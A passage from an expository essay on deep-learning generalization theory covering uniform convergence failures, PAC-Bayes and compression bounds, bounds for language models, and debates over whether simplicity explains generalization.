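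This remains true even if we keep only the classifiers that training could produce and that have a tiny true error. Many researchers had hoped to rescue uniform convergence this way after Zhang and colleagues' random-label experiments. The margin bound does no better, because the weights grow as fast as √n. In this example, R‖w‖/(γ√n) is about 0.94 however large n is.

A real network can behave the same way. Nagarajan and Kolter placed the two classes on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions and trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. Its test error fell steadily with more data. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and flipped its label, which again gives a dataset as likely as the original. The network misclassified all of these points, even when there were about 60,000, because its boundary bulges around each training point. They conjecture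 that deep networks in general learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have many tiny fluctuations.

In both examples, the bad dataset is constructed for one classifier but is also a typical sample, so restricting the theory to typical data doesn't help.

The argument has limits, which Nagarajan and Kolter state:

- It applies to two-sided bounds, which also limit how far the training error can exceed the true error. A purely one-sided bound would escape, but they know of no easy way to make the existing tools one-sided. They show that PAC-Bayes bounds, which look one-sided, are also nearly vacuous in their examples.
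- It doesn't exclude success for networks trained with explicit regularization, such as weight decay.
- It doesn't apply to a modified classifier. Deleting the noise weights in the linear example leaves a classifier with few parameters and a good bound, but this bound says nothing about the original classifier.

The result also doesn't contradict the fundamental theorem, under which learnability requires uniform convergence. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that learnability concerns every possible data source, while the puzzle of deep learning concerns one algorithm on one data source.

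### A prior in place of a count

PAC-Bayes theory doesn't treat all classifiers in a class alike. For a single classifier chosen in advance, the probability that its true error exceeds its training error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). To cover many classifiers at once, we have to divide the allowed failure probability δ among them, and the shares needn't be equal. Let P be a prior, a set of probabilities for the classifiers that we fix before training and that add up to 1. If classifier h gets the share δP(h), then solving e^(−2nε²) = δP(h) for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier satisfies

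true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

If the prior gives N classifiers equal probability, ln(1/P(h)) is ln N, and the bound again depends on the number of classifiers. If the prior instead gives probability 2^(−k) to a classifier described in k bits, the result is the description-length bound that handles random labels correctly.

The general PAC-Bayes inequality covers classifiers that choose their weights at random from a distribution Q each time they make a prediction. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

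average true error ≤ average training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)).

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q has moved from the prior P. A weight that can take almost any value without harming the predictions adds almost nothing to it, while a weight that has to be accurate to 100 binary digits adds about 100 ln 2, or 69. In the digit-reading network that shatters a million points, the 10,000 row numbers together add about 693,000, which is ln 2 for each of the million arbitrary labels. So the precise weights that gave networks their enormous VC dimensions add a lot to the divergence, but only when the trained network needs them.

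### The size of the guarantees

Dziugaite and Roy produced the first useful bounds for networks with more parameters than training examples, a result that *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) calls a milestone. They gave each weight a Gaussian distribution, then adjusted the centers and widths by gradient descent on the bound. For a network with about 470,000 parameters, trained on MNIST digits sorted into two groups, the bound guaranteed an error of at most 16%, compared with about 3% on test images. For the same architecture trained on random labels, the bound was 135%, so it distinguished the two cases, which a measure that ignores the labels cannot do.

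For larger networks, researchers compressed the trained network and calculated bounds from the length of the compressed file. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* did this on ImageNet, but described its bounds as "far from tight". It estimated that a network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy would have a sharp bound if it compressed to 30 kibibytes, about a tenth of the size achieved. At 30 kibibytes, the formula above gives an error of at most 36%, compared with a test error of 30%.

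Sanae Lotfi and colleagues compressed networks much further in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022), and argued that compression alone explains many of the ways networks generalize. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) applies PAC-Bayes to distributions over the data rather than the weights. For a network with 4.2 million parameters, its bound is 8.8%, while the usual weight-based bound is 947%.

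| Bound | Data | Guaranteed error | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | MNIST, two groups | 16% | 50% |
| *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* | ImageNet | 96.5% | 99.9% |
| Lotfi and colleagues | ImageNet | 93.5% | 99.9% |
| Lotfi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 58% | 90% |
| *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization* | small images, ten classes | 8.8% | 90% |

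The last network had a real test error of 0.8%, so even this bound is about ten times too high. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) notes that the best bounds are still much weaker than an estimate from held-out test data.

Most of these guarantees also cover a modified version of the trained network, not the one people would deploy. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out that earlier bounds apply to randomized, rounded or compressed networks and may not hold for the originals. It proposes bounds for the trained network itself.

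### Language models

The formula above requires independent examples, but the words of a text depend on each other. The simplest solution is to count each document as one example. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) explain in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* that modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. Lotfi and colleagues still obtained a bound that beat guessing, but they had to compress the model more than a hundredfold, which severely reduced its performance.

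Later work counts tokens, of which there are far more. This comes at a price, because the guarantee no longer covers new documents. It covers what would happen if we drew each token of the training text again while keeping the text before it. With C for the length of the model's code per training token, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), Finzi and colleagues bound the gap by

C·ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + the loss added by rounding the weights,

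where V is the number of possible tokens and Σ reflects how much the loss varies from token to token. They work through a typical case with 50,000 possible tokens, 20 training tokens per parameter and weights rounded to three bits. The gap is at most about 1.8 nats, while the training loss is about 2. The guaranteed loss of 3.8 nats corresponds to hesitating between 45 equally likely tokens rather than the 7 of the training loss. Pure guessing would mean 50,000.

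In this calculation C depends on the number of parameters, because rounding gives every weight the same number of bits whether or not it stores anything. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, found a shorter code by describing how to retrain a model instead of listing its weights:

1. A student model generates random candidates for its next batch of training data.
2. A teacher model, trained on real text, picks one of the candidates so that the result is a typical sample of the teacher's own output.
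3. The code records only the number of the chosen candidate, and the student trains on that batch.

If student and teacher agree, the first candidate will do, and recording the choice takes almost no bits. If they differ by three bits, finding a suitable candidate takes about eight tries, and recording the choice takes about three bits. Anyone with the list of choices and the same random number generator can rebuild the student exactly.

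The code comes to about one bit per parameter for models trained with 20 tokens per parameter. With Finzi and colleagues' other values unchanged, this lowers the gap from 1.8 nats to about 0.7. Larger models needed fewer bits to reach the same loss, even when they had up to 100 times as many parameters. When Qiu and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the code grew faster than the training loss fell, and the bound was best after about one pass. These results are the best evidence so far that a provable bound can follow what happens in training. However, the guarantee covers only the student, and the teacher would need a separate bound.

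A bound counts as non-vacuous if it beats guessing, even by a small margin. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports such a bound for the small language model GPT-2. It guarantees a loss of at most 14.84 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for guessing and a measured loss of 7.37.

### Do the measures track real performance?

A tight bound may be tight for the wrong reason. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, analyzed the bounds of Lotfi and colleagues and found that most of their value came from the compressed network's training error, which was large and grew with the dataset until it was close to the test error. The complexity term, KL, hardly changed with the amount of data on MNIST or CIFAR-10. The penalty still shrinks with more data because the formula divides KL by n, but KL itself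 doesn't reflect how much a network learns from additional data.

Norms were much less stable. Zhang and Louis trained a ResNet-50 on small pictures of clothing and computed its path norm, a measure that combines the weights along every route through the network. The path norm started at around 100,000 with one optimizer and was around 0.1 with another, but the test error barely changed. A bound based on the probability that a network with random weights would fit the training data worked better. It ranked three datasets correctly by difficulty and rose with the share of wrong labels. However, it can't reflect any effect of the training method, and it relies on approximating the network with a simpler statistical model.

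Large comparisons have had mixed results. In 2019 Yiding Jiang, Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks and tested how well about 40 measures predicted the order of their generalization gaps. PAC-Bayes measures and some measures of sharpness, meaning how steeply the loss rises around the trained weights, did well, but many norms did not. The estimated VC dimension had a rank correlation of about −0.25 with the gap, so networks with a larger VC dimension tended slightly toward smaller gaps. A year later, Dziugaite and colleagues showed that such rankings depend strongly on the experimental conditions.

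Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, extended the comparison to CIFAR-10 images that had been blurred, made noisy or otherwise altered. In one test, each measure had to choose the network with the smallest gap from a set of candidates without access to the altered images. A score of 0 means that it always chose the best candidate, and 1 that it always chose the worst:

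| Method of choosing | Score |
|---|---|
| Sharpness, scaled by the size of the weights | 0.132 |
| Sensitivity of the loss to the input | 0.135 |
| Sharpness | 0.144 |
| Accuracy on held-out normal images | 0.178 |
| Random choice | 0.394 |

The lead over held-out accuracy is well within the uncertainty. Many measures also ranked networks no better than chance when the networks differed only in learning rate.

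The group that includes parameter counts and VC estimates gave mixed results. This is unsurprising because, for two of the three architectures, the candidates differed only in training settings such as the learning rate and dropout, so they all had the same parameter count. Zhang and Louis rated parameter counts among the most stable measures, but this is to be expected because training can't change them.

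### Is there a theorem for simple networks?

Bounds based on short codes or small weights suggest an explanation for why deep learning works. The class of networks is enormous, but training tends to find simple ones among the many that fit the data, and simple networks predict well. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) argues that the last step, from simplicity to good prediction, lacks a proof.

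Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that classical guarantees require a simple class of classifiers, but the individual classifiers can be complicated. For example, take ten classifiers that each assign labels by coin toss. No rule could be more complicated, yet ten classifiers can't shatter more than three points. With 10,000 examples, the training error of all ten is within two percentage points of their true error, with 95% confidence. The new explanation instead attributes good predictions to the simplicity of a single network. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects a network's simplicity to good predictions, and suspect that the word "simplicity" makes an unproved assumption look like the familiar principle of Occam's razor.

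They also doubt that the simplicity of a single classifier is well defined, because the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. They suggest that the reason simple networks predict well might lie in the data, either because the world is simple or because of how people collect and sort data. The reason might also differ from field to field, since some researchers argue that the built-in preferences of ReLU networks suit images but not tables of numbers.

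The best reply draws on Andrew Gordon Wilson's *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, published a year earlier, which relies on the description-length bound. This bound applies to individual classifiers and holds for every source of data. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss bounds of this type in a footnote, objecting that they are tight only if the networks that fit the data are also compressible, which is an assumption about the problem.

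That objection confuses whether a compressible network fits the data with whether the bound applies. The fit depends on the problem, but we can check it after training. If a network compresses to 30 kibibytes and correctly classifies 90% of the ImageNet training images, the 36% bound applies without any assumption that the world is simple.

The choice of language for describing the network matters mainly for small datasets. Switching languages lengthens the description by at most the length of a translation program. A 10-kilobyte program would add 0.74 to the bound for 50,000 images, making the bound useless, but would add almost nothing for two billion tokens of text.

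But Sterkenburg and colleagues are right that the proof doesn't depend on simplicity. A prior that favored complicated networks would give an equally valid bound, provided we chose it before training. Short descriptions help only because there are few of them. At most 2^k classifiers can have a description of k binary digits, so they form a small class, and the theorem is the classical one applied to a series of growing classes. Wilson's reply therefore closes the gap for networks that someone has compressed, and it does so by counting classifiers again. For the uncompressed networks that people use, the link between simplicity and good predictions remains a conjecture with experimental support.
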